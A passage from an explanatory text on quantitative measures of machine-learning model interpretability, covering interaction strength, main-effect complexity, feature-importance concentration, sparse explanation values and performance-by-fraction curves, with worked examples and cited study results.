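Molnar and colleagues computed the measures for seven types of model on four prediction tasks: daily bike rentals (9 features), Boston house prices (13), the temperatures at which materials become superconducting (81), and the age of abalone, a shellfish (8). The additive model in the table is a sum of one curve per feature, and the random forest averages many decision trees. Each cell lists NF, IAS, and MEC, in that order.

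| Model | Bike rentals | Boston Housing | Superconductivity | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 / 0.00 / 1.5 | 13 / 0.00 / 1.0 | 81 / 0.00 / 1.0 | 8 / 0.00 / 1.0 |
| Linear, with a penalty on coefficients | 9 / 0.00 / 1.1 | 8 / 0.00 / 1.0 | 50 / 0.00 / 1.0 | 6 / 0.00 / 1.0 |
| Additive | 8 / 0.00 / 1.6 | 10 / 0.00 / 2.5 | 14 / 0.00 / 1.7 | 4 / 0.00 / 1.1 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 2 / 0.01 / 1.0 | 2 / 0.02 / 1.7 | 3 / 0.22 / 1.0 | 1 / 0.02 / 3.0 |
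| Larger tree | 6 / 0.07 / 1.1 | 4 / 0.12 / 1.9 | 8 / 0.23 / 1.0 | 3 / 0.09 / 2.8 |
| Support vector machine | 8 / 0.04 / 1.6 | 13 / 0.09 / 1.7 | 81 / 0.25 / 2.2 | 8 / 0.12 / 1.0 |
| Random forest | 9 / 0.06 / 1.8 | 13 / 0.10 / 2.5 | 81 / 0.25 / 3.0 | 8 / 0.30 / 1.7 |

Much of this is as expected. The linear and additive models all score 0 for interactions because they have none by design. The linear models have an MEC of 1, except on the bike data, where some features are categories with several levels that a single slope can't describe.

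The measures make it possible to compare models that a structural count cannot, such as the support vector machine and the random forest in the abalone column. The two were equally accurate, with a mean squared error of 4.6. Both use all eight features, and nobody could read either of them directly. But the support vector machine's main effects are straight lines and its interaction strength is less than half the random forest's, so Molnar and colleagues suggest choosing it.

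The depth-2 tree on the superconductivity data uses three features and has at most four leaves, yet its IAS is 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest that uses all 81 features. Even a small tree can contain interactions, because when the result of the top split determines which feature the tree tests next, the effect of the second feature depends on the value of the first. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the two-split tree for "x₁ and x₂" has an IAS of 1/3, and the three-split tree for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" has an IAS of 1, the highest score a product can get. People follow such trees easily because they read one path at a time, without working out the separate effect of each feature.

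Small IAS values are probably unreliable. The depth-2 tree on the abalone data uses only one feature, so it can't have interactions, but its IAS is 0.02. The most likely reason is that an ALE curve built from intervals only approximates the tree's sharp jumps. The tree's MEC of 3.0 makes sense, because four leaves on one feature produce four flat levels, and 4 + 0 − 1 = 3.

A low IAS also doesn't mean that interactions are unimportant for accuracy. Molnar and colleagues conclude that additive effects describe the bike data adequately, since even the random forest scored only 0.06. But in their results, the support vector machine, with an IAS of 0.04, had a mean squared error 21% lower than the additive model's. The two models differ in other ways, so interactions may not explain the whole gap, but interactions that account for only a few percent of the variance in predictions can reduce error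 substantially when the remaining errors are small.

### What the three measures leave out

Molnar and colleagues name three limitations, including that the measures don't account for a model's structure, as the depth-2 tree illustrates. Another is that MEC counts only line segments. A seasonal pattern that repeats every year for ten years would need at least twenty segments, although a person could describe it in one sentence.

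They also note that IAS combines all interactions into one number. Suppose three independent features each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. The functions x₁·x₂·x₃ and x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₃ both have an IAS of 1. The second is much easier to explain, because three small tables, one for each pair of features, describe it completely.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses a finer version of the same idea. It studies learned features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a neural network, and measures how the network's behaviour changes when only some of them are kept. It computes the share of variance left unexplained by the features' individual effects, then the share still unexplained after adding the effects of pairs. For the two functions above, the first share is 1 for both, but the second is 1 for the triple product and 0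 for the sum of pairs.

None of the three measures shows how flexible the model behind the prediction function is. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) proposes a score for this flexibility, based on how similar the model's internal responses are across inputs. If these responses are very similar, the prediction for one input restricts the predictions for others. The score concerns what a model could have learned, so it complements IAS and MEC but can't replace them.

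### When features are correlated

The calculations so far assumed independent features. When features are correlated, you can reasonably separate main effects from interactions in more than one way, and the scores can differ greatly depending on which you choose.

*Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020) derives the exact ALE and partial dependence curves for a linear model with an added x₁·x₂ term. The partial dependence curve for x₂ is the same straight line, 210 + 0.5x₂, whatever the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The ALE curve is that line only when the correlation is zero. At correlations of −0.9 and 0.9 it is a parabola, because the main effect then includes part of the interaction.

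Applied to f = x₁·x₂, with both features following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, Grömping's formula gives each feature a main effect of ρx²/2 plus a constant, where ρ is the correlation. Working out the variances then gives

IAS = (1 − ρ²)² / (1 + ρ²)

The R package *hstats* computes H², which has the same form as IAS but gives a different answer because it uses partial dependence curves for the main effects. For the product, these curves are flat at every correlation, so H² is always 1.

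Another option is to choose the main effects that best fit the predictions. The R package in *midr* (2025) does this with Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, which minimises the squared difference between the model and a sum of low-order effects. For the product, even the best main effects miss a share of (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²)².

| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | H², from partial dependence | IAS, from ALE | Share missed by the best-fitting main effects |
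|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All of these columns are correct. When the correlation is 0.9, x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, so their product is close to x₁², and two curves can predict the model's output for almost every example in the data. But those curves would predict the output badly at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes methods such as partial dependence as "true to the model", which fits the constant 1 in the second column. A low IAS on correlated data supports only the weaker conclusion that the main effects summarise the model well on data like these. Some of the complexity may also have moved from IAS to MEC, since the parabolas need more line segments than flat lines.

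The *hstats* documentation reports an H² of 0.10 for a six-feature model of Miami house prices, so main effects account for about 90% of the variance in the model's predictions. But H² also has practical problems. The documentation warns that it can exceed 1 in extreme cases, because partial dependence uses impossible combinations of features. By default, the package uses only 500 rows to save time, which makes the estimates less stable.

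Using more data seems to be the most reliable way to stabilize the curves. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) compared estimating ALE and partial dependence from training data and from held-out data. Held-out data is cleaner in theory, but in the experiments the bias from using training data was negligible, and the larger size of the training set mattered more. This finding is useful for computing IAS and MEC, since both depend on the quality of the ALE curves. scikit-explain's *Feature Interactions* page shows how to compute both in Python.

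### Counting interacting pairs and non-monotone features

*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, by Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, replaces IAS and MEC with counts. The researchers wanted measures they could use in an automatic search for models that are both accurate and simple. Their definitions depend on the prediction function but not on the distribution of the data.

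Two features j and k don't interact if the prediction function is the sum of one function that ignores j and another that ignores k. With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, and the measure is the share that interact:

NI = number of interacting pairs / (p(p − 1)/2)

To penalise interactions among three or more features, they also count two features as a pair if both interact with a third. For example, floor area and the maintenance fee count as a pair if each interacts with bathrooms.

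A feature is monotone if raising it never lowers the prediction, or never raises it, whatever the other features are. The corresponding measure is

NNM = number of non-monotone features / p

For x₁·x₂ with positive inputs, NI is 1 and NNM is 0, because raising either feature can only raise the product. With inputs on both sides of zero, NNM is also 1, because raising x₁ lowers the product whenever x₂ is negative. This difference in NNM matters to a reader because it shows whether "more of this feature means a higher prediction" is always true.

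In one example, models predicted high-ozone days from 72 weather features. The search found a model that uses 5 features, with no interactions and only one non-monotone feature. Its AUC was 0.878, meaning it scored a random high-ozone day above a random other day 87.8% of the time. An untuned random forest used all 72 features, had interactions between all 2,556 pairs of them, and reached an AUC of 0.839.

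These counts ignore how strong the interactions are. The function x₁ + x₂ + 0.001·x₁·x₂ has the highest possible NI, although its IAS on the standard inputs used earlier is about one in two million. So a random forest with an NI of 1 may have mostly negligible interactions. All the random forests that Molnar and colleagues tested had an IAS of 0.30 or less.

A more serious problem with NNM is that, as computed, it describes the training procedure more than the prediction function. Checking that a feature is monotone for every possible input is difficult, so Schneider and colleagues count a feature as monotone only if the training settings required the learning algorithm to keep it so. For models trained without such a requirement, such as ordinary random forests, they set NNM equal to the share of features used. Such a model would get the worst possible score even if each feature's effect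 happened to go in only one direction. They defend this on the grounds that people who need monotonicity, as lenders often do, need a guarantee, which is reasonable for a lender.

### Counting changes of direction

Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, measure how often a partial dependence curve changes direction. One evaluates the curve at n points and records whether it goes up, goes down or stays level between each point and the next. This gives n − 1 directions and n − 2 places where the direction could change:

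fluctuation ratio = number of changes of direction / (n − 2)

The model's score is the average over its features. A straight line scores 0, and a curve that reverses at every step scores 1.

Munoz and colleagues tested four models that predict crime rates in US communities. The ratio was 0.247 for a random forest, 0.227 for XGBoost (a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees), 0.040 for a neural network and 0 for a linear model.

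Part of the gap between the tree-based models and the neural network may come from the formula. A score of 0 is meant to indicate that all the curves are monotone, but as printed, the formula also counts a change from level to rising. A 12-point curve that is flat, jumps once, and is flat again changes from level to rising and back to level, so it scores 2/10 = 0.2 even though it never falls. A V-shaped curve scores only 0.1, although it does reverse direction. Tree-based models produce staircase curves, and a staircase with three separate jumps scores 0.6. MEC, by contrast, gives the single jump a 1 and the V a 3.

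The ratio also doesn't account for the size of a fluctuation or, by default, the importance of the feature. Holistic AI's implementation, *holisticai.explainability.metrics.fluctuation_ratio*, can weight features by importance, but weighting doesn't make the ratio reflect interactions. If a model computes x₁·x₂ and the features are independent with mean zero, both partial dependence curves are flat. The fluctuation ratio is then 0, the best possible score, even though the model consists entirely of an interaction.

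### Imitating the model with a small tree

Munoz and colleagues also measure how well a small decision tree can imitate a model. They train a tree with three levels on the model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the model's. When the outputs are categories, fidelity is the share of examples on which the two agree. When they are numbers, it is

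fidelity = 1 − average of (|model − surrogate| / the larger of |model| and |surrogate|)

If a model predicts $1,000,000 for an apartment and the surrogate predicts $900,000, the fidelity for that apartment is 0.9.

On the crime data, fidelity was 0.770 for XGBoost, 0.763 for the random forest, 0.674 for the linear model and 0.480 for the neural network. The neural network scored lowest even though its fluctuation ratio of 0.040 made it look almost as simple as the linear model. Its curves are smooth, but a small tree reproduces its predictions poorly.

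The linear model's score is harder to accept, because the model ranks below two collections of trees here even though a linear model is as simple as a model can be by IAS and MEC. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, so it can output at most eight different numbers, while even the two-coefficient apartment formula outputs a different price for every floor area. Trees are poor at representing weighted sums, as the diagonal boundary also showed. Fidelity to a tree measures how tree-like a model is, and a linear surrogate would have given the linear model a perfect score.

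The order changed for yes-or-no outputs. When the task was to predict from census records whether a person has a high income, the linear model (here a logistic regression) had the highest fidelity, 0.895, and the random forest had the lowest, 0.856. The surrogate only had to match which side of a threshold each prediction fell on, which is easier to do by luck. If a model answers "no" for 90% of people, a surrogate that always answers "no" has a fidelity of 0.9 without capturing anything about how the model tells people apart. For numerical outputs, the formula can instead make fidelity too low, because a surrogate output of 0.02 where the model gives 0.01 counts as a 50% error even if the difference hardly matters.

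## How many features does a model rely on?

NF, the number of features used, counts a negligible feature the same as a decisive one. Hurley and Rickard (2008) object to counting nonzero entries for the same reason in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, which compares fifteen ways of scoring whether a list of numbers has a few large entries and many small ones. They add that any noise in the data makes the count useless. One could ignore features below some cut-off, but then the count depends on the cut-off.

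The usual alternative is to compute an importance for every feature and measure how concentrated the importances are.

### Measures of concentration

Permutation importance is a common way to measure the importance of each feature. It shuffles one feature's values among the examples, so that each apartment gets another apartment's floor area, and records how much the model's error rises. Munoz and colleagues rescale the importances to add up to 1. For example, a model's five features might have importances of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

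Their α-feature importance is the smallest share of the features that accounts for at least a fraction α of the total importance. To find it, one adds up the features' importances, largest first, until the sum reaches α. With α = 0.8, the running totals are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85, so it takes three of the five features, and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A lower score means that importance is concentrated in a smaller share of the features.

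The choice of α can determine which of two models looks simpler. Suppose one model gives 0.79 of the importance to one of its eight features and 0.03 to each of the others, while another divides its importance equally among four features and ignores the rest. At α = 0.75, the first model needs one feature and the second needs three. At α = 0.9, the first needs five and the second needs four.

Munoz and colleagues also measure how far the importances are from a uniform spread, in which every feature has the same importance u = 1/n. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of numbers with their average, m = (p + u)/2:

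spread divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ u log₂(u/m)

Equal importances score 0, and the five in the example score 0.10. No model can reach 1, although Munoz and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. A model that relies on only one feature scores 0.61 if there are five features and 0.96 if there are a hundred, so scores from datasets with different numbers of features are hard to compare.

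Entropy is another measure of how evenly the importance is spread:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of the feature importances is 0 when one feature has all the importance, and ln n when n features share it equally. In the example, the entropy is 1.33 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Since e^1.33 is about 3.8, the five importances are as spread out as 3.8 equal ones would be.

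*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses this "effective number" to count learned features in neural networks, and notes that ecologists use the same formula to count species. This number is one of the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to small entries. The Hill number of order 0 is a plain count of the entries above zero, which gives 5 in the example, and it is the most sensitive to negligible features. Order 1 is the exponential of entropy, and order 2 is 1/Σp², which gives 3.1.

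The same idea can apply to parts of a model, such as the splits in a decision tree. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) studies trees whose splits weigh several features at once, and rewards concentrated weights during training. The paper notes that averaging concentration over the splits and then converting to an effective number gives a different answer from averaging the effective numbers. If one split uses a single feature and another uses ten equally, their order-2 effective numbers are 1 and 10, which average 5.5. Their average concentration, Σp², is 0.55, which converts to an effective number of about 1.8.

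### Unused and duplicated features

If someone adds five columns that the model ignores to a dataset with five features, the model's predictions stay the same, but the α-score halves, because three features out of ten are now enough instead of three out of five. The entropy doesn't change, because a feature with no importance adds nothing to the sum.

Duplicates are more complicated because their effect depends on how the model uses them. Suppose the dataset contains the most important feature, floor area, in both square feet and square metres. A learning algorithm might use only one copy or give each copy half the weight. Both models would make the same predictions for every real apartment. The table assumes that a feature's importance divides equally when the model uses both copies.

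| | α-score at 80% | Spread divergence | Gini index | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five features | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| Five unused features added | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| Top feature duplicated, one copy used | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| Top feature duplicated, both copies used | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 5.4 |
| Every feature duplicated, all copies used | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.03 | 7.6 |

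The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the importances sorted from smallest to largest, it is

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ pₖ (n − k + ½)/n

where pₖ is the k-th smallest. Hurley and Rickard recommend it because it was the only one of their fifteen measures to meet all six of their criteria. One criterion is that adding zeros to a list must make it sparser, and another is that duplicating the whole list must leave its sparsity unchanged. Entropy fails both tests in the table.

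However, Hurley and Rickard were thinking of signals, where three nonzero numbers compress a long recording more than a short one. It seems wrong to call a trained model simpler because someone added useless columns to the dataset. The effective number is better for measuring how many features a reader has to learn about, while the α-score and the Gini index are better for measuring how much of the available data the model could do without, as long as the models being compared were given the same columns.

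None of the measures detects when two columns hold the same information. Permutation importance makes the problem worse, because shuffling one copy leaves the other intact. For a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error on the training data by 2 × coefficient² × the feature's variance. If two copies split a coefficient equally, each therefore has a quarter of the original importance. The top feature in the example would become two features with 0.125 each before rescaling, below the features with 0.20 and 0.15. The effective number would rise to 5.6 out of a possible 6, so a model dominated by one quantity would appear to rely on all its features about equally.

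### How the importance method affects the result

Real features are more often correlated than identical. Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model Explainer*, studied models that classify soil, milk, banknotes and other samples from X-ray or gamma-ray spectra. Their eight real datasets had 374 to 1,166 features each, and neighbouring points on a spectrum are highly correlated. They applied two methods to the same trained models: permutation importance and SHAP, a method from game theory that credits each feature with its average contribution over many combinations of the other features. On average, SHAP concentrated importance in fewer features than permutation importance did.

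Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found much larger differences. They computed the entropy of importances for individual predictions on 32 datasets, using feature ablation, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Their feature ablation replaced feature values with averages. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one example, and Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values in a similar way. For the most accurate group of models, on examples that all the models got wrong, the average entropy for the same predictions was 2.57 with feature ablation, 4.97 with LIME and 5.22 with Kernel SHAP. These values correspond to about 13, 144 and 185 equally important features.

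Noise probably accounts for some of this gap. Feature ablation gives an importance of exactly zero to a feature the model doesn't use, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP fitted their linear models to 200 random variations of each example, which can leave a small value on every feature. These small values matter because an unused feature leaves the entropy unchanged only if its measured importance is exactly zero. If the five-feature example had 95 more features that the model didn't use, and each was mistakenly given an importance of 0.002, the effective number would rise from 3.8 to 9.8.

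Pereira and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features in the dataset. Models may rely on more features when more are available, but noise would produce the same pattern, so the correlation doesn't show how much each of these two causes contributes.

### Models of income and crime

Munoz and colleagues computed their measures from permutation importances for the income (Adult) and crime (US-Crime) models described earlier. The numbers here come from their tables, which sometimes differ slightly from their text. The α-scores use α = 0.8.

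| Model | α-score, Adult | Spread divergence, Adult | α-score, US-Crime | Spread divergence, US-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.083 | 0.755 | 0.129 | 0.700 |
| Random forest | 0.125 | 0.728 | 0.089 | 0.723 |
| Linear model | 0.125 | 0.697 | 0.158 | 0.671 |
| Neural network | 0.208 | 0.630 | 0.485 | 0.342 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order on each dataset, apart from one tie. The neural network spread its importance most widely on both datasets. On the crime data, nearly half the features made up 80% of the neural network's total importance, compared with about an eleventh for the random forest.

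The scores for the crime data are consistent with 101 features in total, of which the random forest needed 9, XGBoost 13, the linear model 16 and the neural network 49. The scores for the income data are consistent with 24 columns, of which XGBoost needed 2, the random forest and the linear model 3 each, and the neural network 5. If these counts are right, XGBoost needed only one column fewer than the next-best models on the income data. Some of these columns, such as "Masters", represent only part of a feature, so the scores also depend on how the features are encoded.

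The neural network's high score on the crime data should also be interpreted with some caution, because the network was the least accurate of the four models. Its typical error was 0.181, compared with 0.138 for the linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues advise checking that a model predicts well before interpreting its feature importances. In their tests, one neural network was right only 44% of the time on data where always guessing the more common class would have been right 70%.

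A model can rely mostly on a few features and still have complicated effects. On the income data, XGBoost had the most concentrated importance but also the most jagged curves, with a fluctuation ratio of 0.206 compared with 0 for the linear model. On the crime data, the random forest had both the most concentrated importance and the most jagged curves. A person would have fewer curves to study for these models, but each curve would be harder to describe.

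Three of the four researchers work for Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in scores that businesses can compute and report. The OECD lists α-feature importance in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but says it doesn't vet or endorse the entries, so the listing isn't evidence that the metric works.

Munoz and colleagues also checked whether the features that matter overall are the same ones that matter for particular groups of cases. They divided the crime predictions into four groups, from low to high, and compared each group's top features with the overall top features. Their score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 0.706 for the linear model but 0.196 for the random forest, the most concentrated model. Two lists of nine features with three in common would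 score 3/15 = 0.2. So even a short list of important features may poorly describe what matters in a given case.

### Sparse decisions from models that aren't sparse

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "global sparsity", or how simple a model is overall, from "decision sparsity", which concerns a single prediction. Someone refused a loan, for example, usually wants to know what counted against them, not how many features the bank's model uses for everyone. The paper measures decision sparsity with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), the number of features that have to change to move a case across the boundary between yes and no.

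Each change sets a feature to its value in a reference case, such as the average of the people the model places in the other class. In one of their examples, the model gives a high-risk rating to an applicant who rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000, and has a high-school education. The reference is a low-risk applicant who has a mortgage, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000, and has a bachelor's degree. Each of the three features can have the applicant's value or the reference's, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations to run through the model.

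SEV⁻ is the smallest number of features that must change from the applicant's values to the reference's for the rating to become low. In this example, no single change is enough, but changing the loan amount and either housing or education lowers the rating, so SEV⁻ is 2. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of features that must change from the reference's values to the applicant's for the rating to become high. The larger loan is enough by itself, so SEV⁺ is 1.

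The two numbers differ because the applicant has more than one sufficient reason for a high rating. All eight outcomes fit the rule "high risk if the loan is large, or if the applicant both rents and has only a high-school education". Removing the large loan still leaves the other reason. If a case had ten separate reasons, each sufficient, SEV⁺ would be 1 and SEV⁻ would be 10, and these values would be reversed if the model instead required ten conditions to hold together.

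A model can use many features overall but few in each decision, because most cases are unusual in only a few ways. For example, suppose a linear model uses 20 features, all with nonzero coefficients, and refuses a loan when the score is above 0. The reference applicant scores −1. One applicant matches the reference except for a bad credit history, which adds 2.4 points. Another is slightly worse on all 20 features, adding 0.12 points per feature. Both score 1.4, so the model refuses both.

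| | Bad credit history only | Slightly worse on all 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| SEV⁻ | 1 | 12 |
| SEV⁺ | 1 | 9 |

For the second applicant, resetting 11 features removes 1.32 points, and resetting a twelfth brings the score below 0. The model's global sparsity is the same for both applicants because the same model scores them. Trees can have sparse decisions for a different reason, since each prediction depends only on the features along one path.

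### How sparse decisions are in practice

Sun and colleagues found that models often have low SEVs without special training. They tested two logistic regressions, a boosted collection of trees and a small neural network on German Credit, a dataset with 20 features about loan applicants. Average SEV⁺ ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 and average SEV⁻ from 1.29 to 1.74, even though three of the models used up to all 20 features. But on another set of credit records, from the company FICO, the boosted trees had an average SEV⁻ of about 4.

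Their results on the Adult data show that a model can make sparse decisions without being globally sparse. A logistic regression whose penalty set 88% of its coefficients to zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. Another with almost no zero coefficients averaged 2.30, so the far smaller model's decisions were only slightly sparser. They then trained logistic regressions to have a low SEV⁺, and these averaged 1.00, the lowest possible value, with no zero coefficients and a negligible loss in performance.

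But a low SEV⁺ can be misleading. Suppose the reference in the 20-feature example scored −0.1 instead of −1, and the second applicant still gained 0.12 points from every feature. Any one of those features would now raise the reference above the threshold, so SEV⁺ would be 1. The applicant's score would be 2.3, and all 20 features would have to change to bring it below 0, so SEV⁻ would be 20. Training for a low SEV⁺ can produce this situation, because moving the reference close to the threshold can lower SEV⁺. Sun and colleagues require the reference to stay at least a small margin below the threshold, and they report that their trained models predicted each class about as often as before. Even so, it seems wise to report both SEV⁺ and SEV⁻.

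They also compared SEV⁻ with importance rankings, using a seven-feature model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They changed each defendant's features to the reference values, from most to least important, until the prediction flipped. With rankings from LIME or SHAP, this took about half of the features on average, more than with SEV⁻. Changing the most important features first is therefore not always the way to flip a prediction with the fewest changes, because a feature can raise the score a lot even when other features are enough to produce the same prediction.

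Another method, DiCE, looks for small changes that flip a prediction but has no fixed reference. For one 23-year-old man, its explanation was that the prediction would change to "won't reoffend" if he had committed five juvenile crimes instead of one. The SEV⁻ explanation, one prior crime instead of two, was more sensible. Both explanations change a single feature, so we can't tell which makes sense by counting features.

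Some features can't change, or shouldn't appear in an explanation. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and gender, 34% of the predictions of a linear model trained on these data couldn't be flipped by any combination of the other features, and the average SEV for the rest was 3.20. Retraining the model for this restricted measure reduced the figures to 3% and 1.28, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. They warn that such restrictions may hide bias, since the explanation would leave out age even when age decided the case.

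### The choice of reference

Changing the reference can affect the SEV as much as changing the model can. If the reference in the original 20-feature example were twice as far from the second applicant on every feature, each change would remove 0.24 points instead of 0.12, and SEV⁻ would fall from 12 to 6 with the same model and applicant.

Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) acknowledge this problem in *Improving Decision Sparsity* and note that a distant reference can produce absurd explanations. A 21-year-old with a three-year credit history might learn that a fifteen-year history would have changed the decision, which would mean having had credit at age six. To avoid this, they group the people in the other class into clusters and use the centre of the nearest cluster as the reference. This usually brings the explanation closer to the applicant, but it can take more changes. They also try moving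 the reference slightly further from the boundary, which tends to reduce the number of changes.

In one case from the FICO data, the SEV was 3 with either a single average reference or the nearest cluster, and 2 with the adjusted reference. A version for decision trees gave 1, but it works only on trees, so that figure probably comes from a different model.

For trees, they treat every leaf with the opposite prediction as a possible reference. A case then has an SEV of 1 whenever the other answer to some question on its path leads directly to a leaf with the opposite prediction, because changing the feature in that question is enough to change the prediction. They searched among equally accurate trees and found some with an average SEV of exactly 1.00. This result is useful to the people affected, but it makes SEV nearly useless for comparing trees, because even a tree with 1,024 leaves gets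 a perfect score if the last question on every path separates a yes from a no.

### Features that guarantee a decision

SEV⁺ finds features that are enough to produce a decision when all other features have their reference values. A stricter requirement is that they produce the decision whatever values the other features take. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction in this sense, usually with the other features allowed to vary only within a set distance of their actual values.

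For example, the apartment formula predicts $1,790,000 for an apartment with three bathrooms and 1,000 square feet, which is $790,000 above a threshold of $1,000,000. Suppose that every apartment has at least one bathroom and 300 square feet. Changing only the floor area or only the number of bathrooms can lower the predicted price by at most $700,000, so fixing the other feature guarantees a price above the threshold. Changing both can lower the price by $1,400,000, which would put it below the threshold, so at least one feature has to stay fixed. The smallest guarantee therefore has one feature.

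The smallest set was easy to find because the formula has no interactions, so the largest possible drops add up. One can compute the drop for each feature and free as many features as the margin allows, starting with the smallest drops. For neural networks that are sums of one-feature functions, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that if the network contains interactions, finding the smallest set is as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted network, and can take exponentially many checks. This holds even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. The same paper gives efficient methods for cases where the interactions overlap little, or where the guarantee is stricter than necessary.

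Such guarantees can require many more features than an SEV. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) computed minimal explanations for models that detect attacks on mobile networks, and also counted the features with a positive SHAP value. An explanation is minimal if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee.

| Features in the dataset | In a minimal explanation | With a positive SHAP value |
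|---|---|---|
| 83 | 4–6 | 16–20 |
| 92 | 6–15 | 20–25 |
| 478 | 27–41 | 59–90 |

The SHAP column has the same weakness as NF, so the comparison may understate how concentrated SHAP is. But even the minimal explanations for the largest dataset contain 27 to 41 features, which is a lot to keep in mind for one decision. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) makes this objection to formal guarantees in general. The method it proposes lets the user set the maximum number of features, then looks for the explanation with the least error within that limit. This makes the explanation shorter but gives up certainty.

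## What does performance show when a trained model sees only some of its features?

To find out how well a model would do with only its three most important features, one can remove the information in all the others and measure its performance again. A list of feature importances doesn't show this. Repeating the measurement for every number of top features gives a performance-by-fraction curve, which plots performance against the fraction of features kept. If the model relies on few features, the curve reaches almost its full height at a small fraction.

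The model itself stays fixed. Retraining it on the smaller set of features would produce a new model, whose performance answers a different question.

### How to draw the curve

For a trained model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important.
2. Keep the top fraction of them, starting with none.
3. Ablate the rest, for example by setting each one to its average over the data.
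4. Run the model on the altered inputs and record its performance.
5. Keep a larger fraction and repeat, until the model has all its features.

Performance can mean accuracy on the true outcomes, or how closely the predictions match those the model makes with all its features. If the model has picked up noise, its accuracy on held-out data may improve when it loses a useless feature, so the curve can rise above its final height. The curve can't do this if performance means closeness to the full predictions.

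One common summary of the curve is the smallest fraction of features that reaches a chosen share of full performance, such as 80%. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) defines a version for single predictions called effective complexity, which is the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance while the other features vary. When effective complexity is low, a reader can ignore even some features that affect the prediction, because their effect is small.

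Another common summary is the area under the curve as the fraction of features goes from 0 to 1. The trapezoid rule estimates this area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines.

Both summaries should treat the model's performance with no features as zero. Suppose a model is 90% accurate with all its features and 70% accurate with none, because it then always predicts the more common class. A target of 80% of full accuracy would be 72%, which the model almost reaches without any features. A better target is 86%, which requires 80% of the 20-point gain from using all the features.

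Most research on these curves uses images to judge methods of ranking pixels, with the model held constant. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) describes two early versions. In 2016, Samek and colleagues replaced blocks of pixels with noise, starting with the most important. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a deletion test, which removes pixels from the full image, and an insertion test, which adds them to a blurred image, both starting with the most important pixels. In one of their examples, covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the classification. An insertion curve is a performance-by-fraction curve for a single input.

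### Two models with ten features

Suppose ten features are independent and standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two linear models use all ten. Model A's squared coefficients are 70, 15, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and model B's are all 10. Each feature adds its squared coefficient to the variance of the output, so both outputs have a variance of 100. Setting a feature to its mean removes its contribution, and the share of the output variance that the remaining features recover is

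share recovered = sum of the squared coefficients kept / 100

| Features kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |

A needs two features to recover 80% of the variance, and B needs eight. The area is the sum of the nine inner values and half of each end value, divided by ten, which gives (8.23 + 0.5)/10 = 0.873 for A and (4.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.50 for B. Counting nonzero coefficients would give ten for both.

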